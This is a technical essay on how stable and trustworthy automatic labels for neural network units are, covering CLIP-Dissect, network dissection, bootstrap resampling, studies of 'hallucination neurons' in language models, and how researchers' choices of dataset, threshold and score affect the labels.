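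"Car" is surely among the 20,000 most common English words, however, so CLIP-Dissect must have scored "chevrolet" higher. One likely reason is that it lowers the scores of words that fit the top images of many units. In a network trained on scenes, many units respond to streets and traffic, and "car" fits the top images of all of them, while "chevrolet" fits fewer. The more specific word then scores higher even if the unit responds just as strongly to Fords. Testing whether the make matters would require comparing the unit's activations on Chevrolets and on other cars.

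CLIP-Dissect labels unit 483 "kayaking", and network dissection labels it "water". This difference probably comes as much from the methods as from the vocabularies. Network dissection checks which pixels the unit's mask covers, and these may well be mostly water. CLIP rates the whole photograph, which shows people in kayaks. Oikarinen and Weng judged both labels to match the unit's top five images in each of these cases.

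### Naming herons without any birds

CLIP-Dissect can assign a concept that is missing from the images, which network dissection never does. CIFAR-100 contains no birds or dogs, but using its images, CLIP-Dissect gave the right species to 22 of the 59 bird units in ResNet-50's final layer and the right breed to 46 of the 118 dog units. It correctly named the units for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

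This is possible because CLIP-Dissect picks the word that best fits a unit's top images relative to other units' top images, even if that word describes them poorly. Something about these dolphins and dinosaurs, perhaps a long neck or a grey shape against water, activated the heron units and may also have slightly raised CLIP's rating for "heron".

The result is impressive because random guessing among 1,000 names would be right only once in a thousand tries. But it also makes the usual way of checking a label, which is to look at the unit's images, less reliable. A person who saw "little blue heron" above a row of dolphins would wrongly reject the label. Most of the bird units did have wrong labels, but nobody could have told these from the correct ones by looking at the images without the class names, which hidden units don't have.

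### What the separation costs

With CLIP-Dissect, researchers could use the ADE20k and Pascal photographs in turn, keep the word list the same, and see how many labels still changed. Such tests are quick, because Oikarinen and Weng labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in less than four minutes, while network dissection took more than four hours. However, every label then also depends on a second neural network.

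CLIP works best on the kinds of image and text that are common online. Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may not work on specialised material, such as astronomical images, without a suitable replacement for CLIP. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) replaces CLIP with a model made for breast X-rays and uses a list of mammography concepts. This limits the choice of vocabulary somewhat, because a specialised model can rate only the words it has learned to connect with images.

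CLIP also rates the scene as a whole, so it can confuse a concept with things that occur alongside it. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled a unit that probably detects stripes "zebra" and one that probably detects blue "underwater". It completely missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a unit that responds to cartons is labelled "cat" because cats often sit in them. Its proposed remedy is to compare the top images with contrasting examples and remove what they have in common. For example, an image of a cat on a sofa shares the cat with the top images but not the carton, so removing the shared content leaves the carton.

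A vocabulary of the 20,000 most common English words includes thousands that no photograph can show, such as "because", and many abstract nouns that fit almost anything. CLIP-Dissect always returns the best-matching word, even for a unit with no clear concept. It labeled one first-layer unit in the ResNet-152 "music", though human annotators couldn't find a concept for that unit.

To filter out such cases, Oikarinen and Weng accept a label only if its score is above 0.16. They chose this cutoff so that the accepted labels would do well in their own ratings of whether a label matched a unit's ten top images. About 70% of the units they examined in the ResNet-18 and 78% in the ResNet-50 get a label this way. The cutoff may not suit a different vocabulary. CLIP's probabilities add up to 1 over the vocabulary, so a longer list makes each of them smaller and changes the scores. It also changes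 how much the top image counts relative to the 100th, so the choices of images and vocabulary are not completely separate.

Paid workers rated labels for hidden units on a scale from 1 to 5. Labels from CLIP-Dissect averaged 3.57 and randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, which suggests that the labels are better than chance but far from certain to be right. These workers, too, saw only the ten images that activated each unit most.

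*SAND* (2025) reports a harder test, which generated images from each label and measured the share that ranked among the unit's top 0.1% of inputs. In the last block of ResNet-50, the share was 23% for CLIP-Dissect and 12% for network dissection. Chance would give about 0.1%, so the labels do contain information about hidden units, but both shares are far below the 95% accuracy on final-layer units.

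## How stable a label is when one image collection is resampled

Even after researchers fix the kind of photograph, the vocabulary, the threshold and the matching score, a unit's label can depend on chance, because a probe dataset is only a sample. ADE20k, for example, could have contained other photographs of the same kinds of scene. If a unit's two best concepts have nearly equal scores, the second might have scored higher on those photographs and become the label.

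In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng treat a label as an estimate with a sampling error. A unit and a concept would have an exact IoU if it could be measured on an endless supply of images of one kind. The IoU on a finite probe dataset differs from that value by chance, much as an opinion poll's result differs from the views of the whole electorate.

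Labelling has been described as machine learning in reverse, because researchers search for a human concept that fits a unit instead of a network that fits human labels. Both searches use a sample, so both can overfit. Just as a network may do better on its training data than on new data, a concept may match a unit better on the probe dataset than on other images of the same kind. Picking the best of about 1,200 concepts adds to the problem, because the chosen concept may have scored highest partly by chance.

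### How many samples it takes to separate two concepts

Statistical theory limits how large the error is likely to be. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured IoU of a single concept lies within $r$ of the exact one, where

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples on which the unit, the concept or both are on. No other samples affect the IoU, so a large collection may contain only a few thousand that count. (The table of formulas in the paper prints $n$ as a share of the dataset, but the derivation in its appendix shows that a count is meant.)

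Choosing among many concepts requires all of their scores to be about right at once, so Yan and colleagues divide $\delta$ by the number of concepts, which they give as 1,198 for Broden. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the logarithm becomes log(2 × 1,198/0.05), or about 10.8. If two concepts differ by 0.005 in exact IoU, an error of at most 0.0025 in each score guarantees that the better one's estimated score is at least as high as the other's. Keeping the errors that small takes 10.8/(2 × 0.0025²) samples, or about 860,000.

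| Difference in exact IoU | Largest error allowed | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2,200 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 8,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 216,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 862,000 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of samples required. Vocabulary size matters much less. Detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 1.1 million samples with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and still 350,000 with only two concepts.

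A difference this small decided one of the labels that Ramaswamy and colleagues gave to units on Pascal, where "food" beat "flower" by 0.005. The formula requires independent samples, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so counting pixels overstates the evidence. If Pascal's 10,103 photographs had 100 by 100 pixels each, a mask with τ = 0.005 would cover about 500,000 pixels, and adding the concept's pixels could bring $n$ close to 860,000. But a single plate of food that fills a quarter of a photograph would contribute 2,500 pixels. The number of photographs is a better measure of the evidence, and it is far too small for the bound.

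The bound is conservative, however, because it has to hold for every concept at once and for the least favourable IoU, 0.5. Most real scores are below 0.1 and vary less from sample to sample. For two concepts with IoUs near 0.05, a standard calculation that treats their errors as unrelated reduces the requirement from 860,000 independent samples to about 15,000. Even so, a lead of 0.005 on 10,103 photographs is weak evidence for "food" over "flower".

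The bound also assumes a finite vocabulary, a score between 0 and 1, and images drawn independently from the distribution of interest, according to Yan and colleagues' project page. Photographs collected to show twenty classes of object don't obviously meet the last condition. The theory also takes the unit's "on" samples as given, although network dissection estimates the threshold $T_k$ from the same images.

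### Rare concepts and small samples

Yan and colleagues used simulated data to compare how quickly different scores approach their exact values. The simulated unit was on for 5% of samples. One concept was present in 5% of samples and another in 0.1%. For the rare concept, IoU had much smaller errors than recall, the share of the concept's samples that switch the unit on. This is because recall uses only the samples that contain the concept, about ten in a dataset of 10,000. IoU also uses the samples on which the unit is on, for a total of about 500.

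This is only partly reassuring for network dissection, since the error is small mainly because the IoU itself is small. In the simulation, the rare concept's exact IoU is 0.018, and the typical error with 500 samples is about 0.006, a third of that value.

Accuracy, the share of samples on which unit and concept agree, had the smallest errors, but it would still be a poor way to choose a label. The simulated unit agrees with the common concept on 96% of samples. It would also agree with a concept that never occurs on 95% of samples, because the unit is off on that share of them.

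Yan and colleagues also ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. The four runs labeled one unit "merchandising", "slogan" and, twice, "signage". They labeled another "python" twice, "sculpture" and "reptiles". The researchers consider the labels from larger samples more accurate, as their theory predicts. But CLIP-Dissect's cutoff at the 100th image also gets stricter as the collection grows, so the examples don't show how much of the improvement comes from smaller sampling error.

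### The bootstrap

The bound is a worst case and doesn't use a unit's actual scores. To measure how stable a particular unit's label is, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates collecting new samples. From a probe dataset of, say, 10,000 images, the program draws 10,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some images appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. The program labels the unit on this resample and repeats the procedure, 100 times in their experiments.

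The result is a list of labels with their frequencies. For example, a hypothetical unit might be labeled "waterfall" in 60 of 100 resamples, "mountain" in 30, "cliff" in 6 and something else in 4. The program builds a set of candidate labels by starting with the most frequent and adding the next most frequent until the set accounts for at least 95 resamples. Here the set would be "waterfall", "mountain" and "cliff".

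The method works with any labelling procedure. Yan and colleagues applied it to network dissection and CLIP-Dissect on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, so they placed each patch's activation back at its position to get a map for network dissection. The table shows the average frequency of each unit's most common label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the resamples.

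| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label, network dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Top label, CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Labels for 90%, network dissection | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
| Labels for 90%, CLIP-Dissect | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

If a unit's most frequent label appears in a fraction $f$ of resamples, two resamples give the unit the same label with a probability between $f^2$ and $f$. For network dissection, this means that on average between 21% and 37% of labels would change from one resample to the next on ResNet-50, and at least 72% would change on ConvNeXt-Base.

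The bootstrap results give roughly the baseline that the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal lacked. About half of the labels changed in that comparison, and some of those changes were probably sampling error. It is hard to say how many, because the bootstrap used different networks and images. Ramaswamy and colleagues also counted only units that passed the IoU cutoff on both collections, whereas the bootstrap averages apparently include units with very low scores, whose labels should be the least stable.

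Low scores could also explain the result for ConvNeXt-Base. If most of its units match no concept well, many concepts will have nearly equal scores, and a few photographs will determine which one becomes the label. Comparing the units' best IoUs across the three networks would test this.

Yan and colleagues suggest that network dissection is more stable than CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 because it takes into account where in the image a unit responds. Another likely reason is that CLIP-Dissect relies mostly on a few top images, each of which is missing from 37% of resamples. Neither explanation fits ConvNeXt-Base, where CLIP-Dissect was more stable.

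A stable label isn't necessarily a good one. Without an activation threshold, every unit would get the same uninformative label, and that label would probably stay the same in every resample. The 91.3% for ViT-B/16 could mean that its units respond clearly more to one concept than to others, or that a few large concepts become the label for many units regardless of what the units respond to.

The bootstrap takes fairly little compute because the images pass through the network only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base with Broden's concepts, computing the activations took 212 seconds and the 100 resamples added 65. With 20,000 words instead, the activations took 278 seconds and the resamples 349. Yan and colleagues attribute the longer resampling time to CLIP-Dissect's comparison function, which is slow with a long word list.

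### The guarantee for the set of labels

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the candidate set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that this concept is in the vocabulary and that its exact score exceeds every other score by some margin. The sampling bound then limits how often a single run picks the wrong concept. If the set covers the concepts picked in at least 95 of 100 runs, it can omit the right concept only if that concept was picked in five runs or fewer, which is very unlikely when a single run usually picks the right one.

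The printed formula doesn't match this reasoning. The appendix swaps the main text's probabilities of a right and a wrong run, but in both versions the guarantee drops to zero for a set that includes every label that occurred, even though that set is the least likely to miss anything. This is probably an algebra mistake, and the argument in words doesn't need the formula.

A bigger problem is that the proof treats the 100 runs as independent experiments, although they all resample one dataset. If that dataset contains unusually few waterfalls, most of the resamples will too, and most of the runs will make the same mistake. The bound on a single run's error rate is also very loose. For a margin of 0.005 and 1,198 concepts, it is below 100% only with more than about 620,000 samples. For units whose top concepts have similar scores, the set usefully describes how much the label varies, but the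 guarantee adds little.

### What resampling cannot reveal

A resample contains only images from the original collection, so it can't include an object that the collection lacks, and it leaves the base rates and the threshold $T_k$ almost unchanged. A label can therefore be stable across resamples of one collection and still differ on another. For the unit labeled "pool table" on ADE20k and "TV" on Pascal, the IoU for "TV" on ADE20k was 0.0, so it would also be 0.0 in every resample of ADE20k. A bootstrap could return "pool table" every time on ADE20k and "TV" every time on Pascal.

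Adding more photographs of the same kind wouldn't remove the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal either. The exact IoU is defined for one distribution of images, and the two datasets come from different distributions. Enlarging ADE20k would bring the measured IoU closer to the exact IoU for its own distribution, but the concept that scores highest on that distribution may differ from the one that scores highest on Pascal's.

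Resampling can, however, change a result more than new data does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied circuits, which are sets of connections in a language model that together perform a task, such as choosing the right verb form. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is IoU applied to sets of connections. The average overlap was 0.561 across 100 bootstrap resamples and 0.790 across newly generated datasets.

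But the new datasets came from the same sources of test sentences as the old ones, so they are more like a fresh batch of ADE20k photographs than a switch to Pascal. A bootstrap resample repeats some examples and omits others, so it has less variety than a new dataset of the same size. This may be why the circuits found with bootstrap resamples overlapped less.

*Certified Circuits* describes a method for finding more stable circuits. It searches for a circuit on many random subsets of the data and keeps only the components whose role is stable across them. This guarantees that the selected circuit stays the same when a limited number of examples change. The guarantee doesn't cover replacing one collection with another, because that changes every example.

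### Resampling and new datasets in the search for "hallucination neurons"

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of resampling and of a new dataset on the same kind of result in language models. It re-examined the claim in *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, that is, give a plausible but false answer.

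In this search, the researchers choose the concept in advance and look for neurons that match it. Gao and colleagues asked models trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and separated the correct answers from the false ones. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the answer. They then trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty, which sets most neurons' weights to exactly zero, and took the hallucination neurons from the few with nonzero weights.

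For Gemma-3-4B, the classifier correctly classified 76.9% of TriviaQA answers and 71.0% of answers to biomedical questions, which it had not seen in training. With the same number of randomly chosen neurons, accuracy was 62.0% and 56.0%. On questions about invented things, however, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

Cavus and colleagues ran the search separately on TriviaQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ and general web questions from NQ-Open, using Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma. The models answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept only those with ten correct or ten incorrect answers. The search selected between two and ten of the 348,160 neurons, depending on the model and dataset.

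They propose five checks for claims of this kind. These are the results for Gemma on the three that use one dataset at a time:

| Check | Flagged if | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | Over about 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlap (Jaccard index) between bootstrap resamples | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank highest with an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

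Every result fails its check, probably for the same reason. When several neurons have nearly the same activations, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. An L2 penalty spreads the weight over the group, so it produces a different ranking.

The bootstrap result is less precise than it looks because it comes from only five resamples and compares very small sets of neurons. If two sets of four neurons differ in one neuron, they share three of the five distinct neurons between them, an overlap of 0.6, which is already below the limit. Cavus and colleagues call their limits guidelines. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a limit of 0.8 for circuits, with at least 100 resamples.

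Changing the dataset affected the selection more than resampling did. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, an overlap of 0.286. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, an overlap of 0.077, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. All three overlaps are below the lowest bootstrap overlap, 0.45. Still, four shared neurons is far more than the 0.0002 that two random sets of these sizes would share on average. One neuron, 4146 in layer 16, was selected for Gemma on both TriviaQA and BioASQ and for MedGemma on BioASQ.

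### What held up

The selected neurons still predicted hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say the first two exceed the original results, but they compare the AUROC's distance from 0.5 with a different quantity, Gao and colleagues' advantage in accuracy over random neurons.

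A classifier trained on one dataset also worked to some extent on the others, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. This held even for BioASQ and NQ-Open, which had no selected neurons in common. Information about hallucination therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, and different small sets of them can be used to detect it.

The NQ-Open classifier ranked BioASQ answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.809, but its cutoff for labeling an answer a hallucination was wrong for the new questions. Its yes-or-no predictions had a balanced accuracy of only 54.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

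Evidence that the neurons cause hallucinations is weaker. Switching off nine of them reduced Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. Switching off random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may be unrelated to which neurons were selected. A drop is also odd, because removing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. It possibly occurred because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including any that were more active on correct answers. They also say they can't rule out general damage to the model. Gao and colleagues had tested a different effect and found that amplifying the neurons generally made models more willing to accept false premises and harmful requests.

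Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, switched such neurons off in three models and found no significant effect on hallucination rates. They also tested transfer across more varied tasks, using five models and six subjects (trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code). The average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. When they retrained the classifiers with different random seeds, the selected sets had an average overlap of 0.467. They interpret this as moderate agreement and evidence of a real signal, but this overlap would fail Cavus and colleagues' check.

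The weaker transfer is probably related to differences between the tasks. Cavus and colleagues' datasets all contain factual questions, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, and counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. A neuron that is active when a model invents a fact may not be active when it misjudges a headline. Transfer was best between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722. The researchers suggest that both subjects need structured reasoning, but both tests are also multiple-choice, so the classifiers may have learned something about the answer format.

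## Thresholds and datasets as researcher degrees of freedom

Anyone who labels units has to choose the images, the vocabulary, the activation quantile, the matching score and the cutoff. Several options are often equally defensible but can lead to different labels. Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. Psychologists and statisticians have explained how these choices can bias a result even when nobody intends to mislead.

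### Where the idea comes from

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They simulated experiments with no real effect, in which a researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after checking the result, adjust for gender, or drop one of three conditions. With a standard test, 5% of such experiments should give a false positive. When the simulated researcher used all four options and kept any analysis that gave a significant result, the rate rose to about 61%.

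In *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), Gelman and Loken pointed out that even a researcher who runs only one analysis may choose it after seeing the data. With different data, the same researcher would have made a different choice that seemed just as natural, so the result looks more conclusive than it is.

As a remedy, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues suggested running every reasonable version of an analysis and showing all the results in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They did this for a study that had linked women's fertility to their religious and political attitudes. Ordinary decisions about processing the data led to more than a hundred versions of the dataset, and several of the original findings depended on which version was used.

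The comparison with unit labels isn't exact, because network dissection doesn't test a hypothesis and so has no 5% error rate to inflate. But a researcher may still prefer some results, such as a layer with many labelled units or a unit with a particular name. Zhou and colleagues, for example, chose a strict quantile to reveal fine-grained concepts. They gave this reason openly, and it's a good one, but it means they chose the setting for the kind of label it produces.

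### How many labellings a small grid allows

Every option in this table comes from published work or code.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Broden, ADE20k, Pascal | 3 |
| Vocabulary | Annotators' concepts, a segmentation model's concepts | 2 |
| Activation quantile (τ) | 0.005, 0.01 | 2 |
| Matching score | IoU, IoU corrected for chance | 2 |
| Cutoff | 0.04, 0.05 | 2 |

These options allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 labellings of the same network. The cutoff can't change which concept scores highest, so each unit has 24 best matches, one for each combination of the other options. The cutoff determines which of these matches count as labels.

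Most units would probably get only a few different names across the 24 labellings. The risk is greater for someone who wants to show that a network has a unit for a particular concept. A layer of 512 units has 12,288 best matches across the grid, and one suitable match is enough for a figure in a paper. If each labelling had a 5% chance of wrongly giving a unit the wanted name, and the 24 labellings were independent, the chance of at least one such error for that unit would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The labellings share a network and many photographs, so the real figure would be lower, though it could still be far above 5%.

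In MIT CSAIL's list of 256 units, raising the cutoff from 0.04 to 0.05, the smallest step in the grid, would remove between 14 and 39 of the 99 labels.

### What published work used

Network dissection has spread to fields where Broden's photographs and concepts are of little use. *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* applies it to networks that outline tumours in brain scans, where a filter might respond to swollen or dead tissue. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes voxels, which are small volumes of the brain, by dissecting networks trained to predict their responses. *A deep learning approach for complex microstructure inference* applies it to images of a material's fine structure. The table also includes the default settings in later network dissection code.

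| Work | Settings |
|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | Broden; top 0.5% of positions; IoU above 0.04 |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same, with other quantiles from 0.25% to 4% for comparison |
| Bau and colleagues, 2020 | Validation images with a segmentation model; top 1% of positions; IoU above 0.04 |
| Later dissection code | Top 0.5% of positions; IoU above 0.05 and a second score above 0.01 |
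| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ADE20k and Pascal, separately; IoU above 0.04 |
| La Rosa and colleagues | Quantiles from the top 0.5% to the top 50%, and five separate activation ranges |
| Oikarinen and Weng | Top 100 images, weighted by rank; score above 0.16 |
| *A deep learning approach for complex microstructure inference* | Top 1% of the activation map |
| *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* | Places365 images |
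| Oikarinen and colleagues, for hidden units | Top 0.5% of whole images |

The same percentage threshold can have different effects depending on whether it applies to the whole dataset or to each image. In the original method, it applies to the whole dataset, so a unit can have no "on" region in most photographs. The microstructure study describes keeping the largest 1.0% "of the activation map". If that means each map separately, every image has an "on" region, even if it contains nothing the unit responds to.

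Oikarinen and colleagues took the activation threshold of 0.005 from network dissection but applied it to whole images instead of positions, so a unit is on for 0.5% of the images. Each ImageNet class occurs in only 0.1% of them, so even a perfect detector of one class could reach an IoU of only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The vocabulary also contained broader classes, and one five times as large could score up to 1. The threshold may therefore favour broader concepts here, although it favours specific ones on Broden.

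Later network dissection code can also choose each unit's threshold automatically, by picking the activation level at which the unit's mask and a concept share the largest fraction of their combined information. It can use separate images to choose the threshold and to score the unit, but by default it uses the same images for both, so a good score may partly reflect the search for a good threshold.

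Another option is to use the threshold with the highest IoU for each pair of unit and concept, so that mask size can vary with concept size. But the old IoU cutoff would then lose most of its meaning, because a mask that covers everything has an IoU of 0.09 with a colour that covers 9% of the pixels, whatever the unit responds to.

### Were the choices undisclosed?

*False-Positive Psychology* blames "undisclosed flexibility" in its subtitle. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem with τ by stating their value and showing what happened to the labels at other values. They were less thorough with the IoU cutoff, because they didn't give the counts at other values.

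Later users of the method handle the threshold and dataset differently. La Rosa and colleagues explored many more quantiles than the originators had, and Ramaswamy and colleagues compared two image collections. The microstructure study states its threshold, 1.0%, but gives no reason for it where it describes the step. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review, describes thresholding at "the top quantile level" without giving a number. In the review's description, the researcher first defines a set of relevant concepts, so each neuroimaging study may have its own vocabulary.

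On this evidence, papers often state their threshold or dataset without testing alternatives. Stating the choice lets others repeat the analysis, but it doesn't show whether a different choice would have changed the label. Simmons and colleagues asked researchers to report both what they chose and what the alternative would have produced. Under their rules, authors who exclude observations must also report the results with those observations included.

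### Is a cutoff of 0.04 too low?

In the most direct criticism of the IoU cutoff, which comes from philosophy, Freiesleben (2023) calls 0.04 surprisingly low and objects that Bau and colleagues didn't explain it (*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). He adds that even their best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the cutoff, and these cover about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset. Up to 37 units share the label "airplane".

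Part of this criticism misinterprets IoU. Freiesleben describes the cutoff as "highlighting the same regions in 4% of cases", but IoU measures how much two regions overlap, not a share of cases. If a mask and a concept each cover 500 pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means that they overlap in about 38 pixels, or 7.7% of each. If the concept is much larger than the mask, the IoU can be below 0.04 even when most of the mask falls within the concept, as with "brown" in the earlier example. At the original quantile, a randomly placed mask has an average IoU below 0.005, so the cutoff is at least eight times the level expected by chance.

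The cutoff still has no justification, and it isn't very difficult to pass. Even the random mixtures of AlexNet's units matched about a fifth as many distinct concepts as the units themselves. Some of those matches may be real, since a mixture can keep the response of a unit it contains. But it is hard to argue that every direction that scores above 0.04 has a special connection with its concept.

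The advantage of a shared default cutoff is that nobody can adjust it to obtain more detectors. The 5% significance level, also arbitrary, is useful in statistics for the same reason. But this protection depends on everyone using the same value, and the later code already uses a different one. Researchers can also still choose the images, and that choice probably affects a unit's name more than the cutoff does.

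Rankings of networks are also more stable than individual labels, which is a good defence of the comparisons for which Bau and colleagues introduced the cutoff. That stability doesn't help someone decide whether a particular unit with an IoU of 0.043 detects boats.

Freiesleben's second objection applies at any cutoff. He argues that a unit represents a concept only if removing the unit also impairs the network's use of that concept. He considers the published effects of removing units small, at around 8% of performance on the affected class on average, with one extreme case of 50%. The ski-resort experiment is stronger evidence that a few units can matter, but it measured damage to the class "ski resort". Testing the label "snow" would require checking whether the network became worse at using snow.

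Researchers could base the cutoff on evidence instead of convention. For example, they could use the same images to label the units of an untrained network with the same architecture, then set the cutoff at the score that only 5% of those units exceed. The cutoff would then change with the activation quantile and the concept vocabulary, as it should.

### Which images did the raters see?

One piece of evidence for the program's labels is that human raters approved 71% of them in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Approval was highest for scenes, at 86%.

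But the 71% covers only the 194 units that counted as interpretable. If none of the layer's other 62 units had a suitable label, the share for the whole layer would be 54%.

The ratings also provide little evidence about the 0.04 cutoff, because Zhou and colleagues report approval by layer and by kind of concept, but not by IoU. Many of the 194 labels probably scored below the cutoff, since only 99 units pass in MIT CSAIL's list for a layer of the same size. Plotting approval against IoU would show whether labels become noticeably worse below 0.04 or decline gradually in quality, which would make any cutoff arbitrary.

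The choice of images matters here as well. Bau and colleagues don't say which dataset the raters' images came from. Oikarinen and colleagues classify it as a dataset made specifically for evaluation, which is also how they classify Broden, so it was probably Broden.

If raters validate a label using images from the probe dataset, their ratings also depend on the choice of dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled unit 446 "pool table" on ADE20k and "TV" on Pascal. Raters shown the ADE20k images that most strongly activate the unit would probably see pool tables and approve the first label, while raters shown the equivalent Pascal images would probably see TVs and approve the second. Both labels could pass, and the ratings wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

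Oikarinen and colleagues recommend checking labels on different images from those that produced them, so that a label doesn't pass only because it fits the peculiarities of one sample. But if both sets of images come from ADE20k, raters will still see pool tables. Detecting the disagreement requires images from a second source, or photographs chosen for their content, such as photographs of TVs.

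Showing raters only the images that activate a unit most strongly also prevents them from telling whether a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no human study had used a score that detects both overly broad and overly narrow labels. One reason is cost, since raters would also have to examine many images on which the unit is off, most of which don't show the concept. A cheaper design would show raters a disproportionate number of active images and then correct for the uneven sampling.

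### The matching score is also a choice

Network dissection uses IoU, but other methods use correlation, accuracy or one-sided scores. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores with two simple checks. In the missing labels test, they took the best or correct concept for a unit and deleted a random half of its labels, as if half of the horses in a dataset had no annotation. In the extra labels test, they added the concept's label to random inputs until it had twice as many labels. Both changes make the concept a worse description of the unit, so the score should fall.

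The invented dataset from earlier shows how scores can fail. Of its 100,000 pixels, the mask covers 500, horses cover 1,000, and the two overlap on 300.

| Score | Original labels | Half removed | Doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Share of the mask on horses | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Share of horse pixels in the mask | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy (share of pixels on which mask and labels agree) | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.981 |

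The share of the mask that covers horses doesn't fall when the program falsely labels 1,000 more pixels as horse, because almost all of them lie outside the mask. The share of horse pixels inside the mask doesn't fall when half of the horse labels are removed. Accuracy rises after that removal, because most horse pixels lay outside the mask and had counted as disagreements.

A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units, both in real networks and in simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly. Only five scores passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. One failing score, the share of active inputs that show the concept, never fell in the extra labels test. Another, the area under the ROC curve, is a common measure of classifiers but fell for only 59% of real units. Oikarinen and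 colleagues trace most failures to rare concepts. When a concept is rare, nearly all inputs lack it and leave the unit off, and some scores depend mainly on those inputs.

IoU passed on average, with 93.6% in the missing labels test, but not in every network. For the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the figure was only 56.8%. The quantile may be responsible. Let $M$ be the size of the mask, $C$ the size of the concept and $I$ their overlap. Removing half of the labels changes the IoU, on average, from about

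$$\frac{I}{M+C-I} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{I}{2M+C-I}$$

The denominator grows by $M$. If the mask is much smaller than the concept, this lowers the score only slightly, and the random choice of which labels to delete can hide the drop. The quality of a matching score may therefore depend on the activation threshold.

The formula also shows that the expected IoU falls for any concept that overlaps the mask, whether or not the concept is the right one, so the test can rule out a bad score but can't confirm a label. For hidden units, Oikarinen and colleagues took the concept with the highest IoU as the correct one, since nobody knows what those units respond to.

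Another test used units with known concepts, mostly in final layers, and measured how well each score ranked correct pairs of unit and concept above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81, and the share of active inputs that show the concept 0.67. Correlation also uses the activations directly and needs no quantile, which removes one of the researcher's choices. But it measures how well a concept predicts activations at every strength, so someone who wants to know only what causes the strongest responses may still prefer a threshold.

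Cosine similarity also did well, at 0.87, but it is sensitive to constant shifts in activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of bird-concept units, its result on those units dropped from 0.90 to 0.04. The other scores stayed the same, as they should, because a constant shift doesn't change which inputs activate a unit more than others.

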